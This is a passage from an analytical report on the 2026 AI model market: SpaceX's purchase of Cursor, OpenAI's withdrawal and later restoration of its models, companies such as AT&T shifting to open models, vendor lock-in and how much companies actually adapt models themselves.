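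The sale closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, so it could build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. It had already announced that it planned to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing.

Cursor and SpaceX released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, before the sale had closed. Cursor has not said whether this was the promised model. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how developers worked and how AI agents behaved in their code. The companies wanted a general model, so unlike Composer, it was also trained on science, research papers and office work.

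Grok 4.7 followed, built on a larger base model. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* reports a score of 19.6 per cent on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, almost the same as Harvey reported for Tenet. The two companies ran the test separately, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a company that had specialised in coding was now helping to build a general model that performed about as well in law as a legal specialist. Even with SpaceX's computing, Cursor did not have the best coding model by its own measure. On CursorBench 4.0, a newer version of Cursor's own test, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 51.8 per cent.

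The Composer models are some evidence that specialisation spreads capability. Before the April agreement, Cursor, a start-up with no base model of its own, had adapted a model that anyone could download and come close to the frontier models on coding tests. Composer 2.5, released after the agreement but before the sale, came within four points of the leading coding agent at about a tenth of the price. The partnership may have contributed to that later result, since Cursor and SpaceX were training Composer together on SpaceX's machines by June, according to IDC. Cursor's customers gained a cheaper option, and its shareholders received $60 billion in stock in the sale.

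Later events support the view that specialising concentrates capability. Cursor said it joined SpaceX because it was short of computing power, which adaptation was supposed to save. Years of its customers' coding sessions then became training data for a frontier developer. Garicano and Saa-Requejo had argued that contracts usually stop developers from learning from their business customers, but SpaceX could get such data by buying the company that held it. Cursor has not disclosed how much of the data came from businesses rather than individual users.

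The sale did not clearly make the market for frontier models more concentrated. xAI already trained such models but was behind Anthropic, so Cursor's data and staff may have made xAI a stronger competitor. The market more clearly lost an independent company that could choose its base model freely, although Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and has promised more models of that size.

### When OpenAI withdrew its models

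Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) set a shutoff date of 12 November and ruled out supplying new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

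IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also pointed to a commercial motive, and described access to models as having become a "competitive instrument". OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including after its own Codex became a direct rival. Competition over coding tools alone had therefore not been enough to make OpenAI stop, but a rival developer's ownership of Cursor was. Anthropic had acted similarly in June 2025, when it cut the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

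OpenAI then extended the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement adds protections covering how SpaceX can use the models and their output.

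Cursor was better placed than most customers to survive a cutoff. It had its own model, Composer, as well as the Grok models and other suppliers, and developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor evidently still wanted OpenAI's models, so Composer gave it a fallback but did not remove its need for the strongest outside models.

### AT&T and cheaper routine work

AT&T, the American telephone company, does not need to sell a model or beat a frontier developer. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs roughly 40 per cent of its AI work on open models, a share it aims to raise to 70 per cent within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 that draws partly on the Financial Times. AT&T tunes some of these models on its own data and reports that they match or beat closed models on certain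 tasks.

If AT&T's work is spread evenly across its tokens, moving another 30 per cent would shift 13.5 billion tokens a day. Each dollar saved per million tokens would then be worth

13,500 × $1 × 365 = $4.9 million a year

That would pay for a serious adaptation team, but it is small for a company of AT&T's size. AT&T gains a lower bill and a better bargaining position. It has not disclosed how much of its open-model work runs on tuned models, so the 40 per cent is a better measure of its move away from closed developers than of specialisation.

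Other companies are moving work for similar reasons. In January, the dating service Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has begun sending some users' requests to open models. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, uses open models for its internal chat system so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model. Neither company had to train a model to get these benefits.

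### Reddit and adaptation on a vendor's platform

Reddit instead adapted a closed model, Amazon's Nova, to detect threats, using Nova Forge. The result may be as good as an adapted open model in day-to-day use, but the two differ when the customer and the vendor disagree.

Suppose a company would have to spend $300,000 to rebuild its vendor-hosted model on an open base, and expects the replacement to last two years. The vendor can raise its yearly charge by almost $150,000 before the company would save money by leaving. A company that had adapted an open model on rented machines could move the weights to another host. If moving cost $20,000 of an engineer's time, the first host could raise its yearly charge by only about $10,000 over the same two years before the company would save money by leaving.

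Amazon also decides when to retire its base model. In exchange, Reddit gets Amazon's curated training data and intermediate versions of the model. That can be a sensible bargain for a company that mainly wants a better content filter. But while more organisations get specialised models this way, they still depend on the largest suppliers, and part of the financial gain goes to Amazon.

Companies that build on open-weight models may still have to negotiate with the supplier. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to the model as a service and earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Harvey's annualised revenue is more than $350 million, according to The Next Web. If Harvey's product counts as such a service, Moonshot can negotiate a fee for Tenet. Harvey could adapt a different base model instead, so the fee could not reasonably exceed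 the cost of switching.

### Databricks and ServiceNow

Some companies have abandoned their own models. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses on technology, reports that Databricks stopped work on its DBRX model because costs stayed too high. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, stopped updating its model and now supports models from other suppliers.

Forrester treats the Databricks and ServiceNow cases as retreats from more general models, and contrasts them with newer companies that adapt open models for one field. If that is right, the two cases are evidence that building a general model is a poor business for most software companies, but they are little evidence about whether adapting an open model is profitable. The retreats reduce the number of independent suppliers of base models. They also make commercial sense, since a company whose customers want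 a choice of models can sell tools that work with all of them.

### How frontier developers have responded

Frontier developers have entered the specialists' markets. They have gone furthest in coding, with Claude Code and Codex. In law, OpenAI offers Astra for Law, which adds legal sources and instructions to its general model. Anthropic introduced Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 and Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, which connect its general models to the databases that people in those fields use. These products don't require separate base models, so a developer can move them to its next general model with little effort. A specialist that has retrained an open model has to repeat much of that work when it moves to a newer one.

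Developers have been inconsistent about training models for customers. OpenAI helped Harvey build a custom version of GPT-4 but is now closing its self-service fine-tuning. Amazon and Microsoft are instead expanding their model-training services, and both own large cloud businesses that earn money when customers train and run models. A developer without a cloud business gains less when customers train models and may prefer to sell a finished product.

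A developer that invests in a specialist shares in its success even if the specialist stops buying the developer's models. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, which was valued at $15.5 billion when it launched Tenet. The Next Web observes that Harvey built Tenet partly to depend less on its backer. It also argues that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one, but this is only partly true because Harvey still needs computing for every task. Harvey avoids paying the closed developer's profit margin, though Tenet costs slightly more per task than the unadapted Kimi K3.

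OpenAI may therefore lose sales to Tenet but gain from a rise in the value of its Harvey shares. That could soften competition between them, but a minority investor cannot necessarily stop a company from changing suppliers, and OpenAI evidently did not stop Harvey. SpaceX gained much more control over Cursor by buying it.

Developers are also competing to reassure customers about their data. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days, which angered many companies (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). OpenAI responded in August by advertising that business customers could still choose to have nothing stored. Both companies say they don't train on business customers' data. The dispute suggests that customers have some influence over terms as well as prices because they can threaten to leave. But when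 one frontier developer adopts an unpopular policy, the first to benefit may be another frontier developer.

### How many companies adapt models

There are few reliable figures on how many companies adapt models. Most accounts come from firms with something to sell, and most measure interest in open models rather than training. In all of them, adaptation is still unusual.

Forrester calls the release of custom models by businesses "a relative trickle". Its examples include the insurer Travelers, which has a model for underwriting, and Tech Mahindra, an Indian technology company that is tuning models for Hindi and other languages. Forrester gives no sample or percentage. But it invites clients to book advice on the subject, so it would have little reason to understate how common adaptation is, which makes "trickle" more believable.

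*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that several technology executives described experiments with open models, but that these models remained far from the norm in large companies. Scott Likens of PwC, which advises businesses on AI, said open models were among the top three topics his clients raised, but that he did not see them used at scale. Smartsheet, a software company, was considering open models but still mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's.

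Interest in open models has grown. AlphaSense, which sells a tool for searching company documents, found a sixfold rise in mentions of them at American companies' earnings calls and investor meetings in August and September 2026, compared with a year earlier. Executives have reasons to mention a fashionable way of cutting costs, so this is weak evidence of what their companies do. Vercel has firmer evidence. About one in eight of its enterprise customers were running an open model in production in June, but the count includes customers whose models were not adapted. The share among ordinary companies is probably lower, because Vercel's customers build a lot of software, although the count also misses models that companies run elsewhere.

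Allen Institute researcher Iz Beltagy told Kulp that the businesses most interested in open models are regulated ones that need to keep data on their own machines and those with enough traffic for the cost per request to matter. If so, adaptation will spread first among large or heavily regulated companies, and small firms will more often buy specialised models than make them.

### Why failures are hard to find

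Companies announce models that work and seldom announce those that don't. Suppose 100 companies adapt a model and 30 succeed. If 18 of those 30 publish their results and only two of the other 70 do, 90 per cent of the published cases will be successes, even though only 30 per cent of the companies succeeded. Nobody knows the real numbers, but even a much milder bias would make the published cases a poor guide to a company's chances of success.

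Companies also usually publish scores at launch, when their models compare best with the alternatives, and have little reason to publish new ones after a general model overtakes theirs. Launch announcements reveal little about how much a model is used. Thomson, for example, handles at most a tenth of the inference in Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. Announcements can also leave out the supplier on which a model depends, as Cursor's did when it didn't mention Kimi.

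Companies also keep some successes secret. A hedge fund whose adapted model found profitable trades would have good reason not to advertise it, and an insurer might not want competitors to know how it prices risk. Published cases probably overstate how often adaptation works, but may miss some of the companies that gain most from it.

Companies that host adapted models, such as Fireworks and Amazon, have better evidence. They could report how many customers trained a model, how many deployed it and how many still used it a year later. Those figures would include failures that customers don't disclose.
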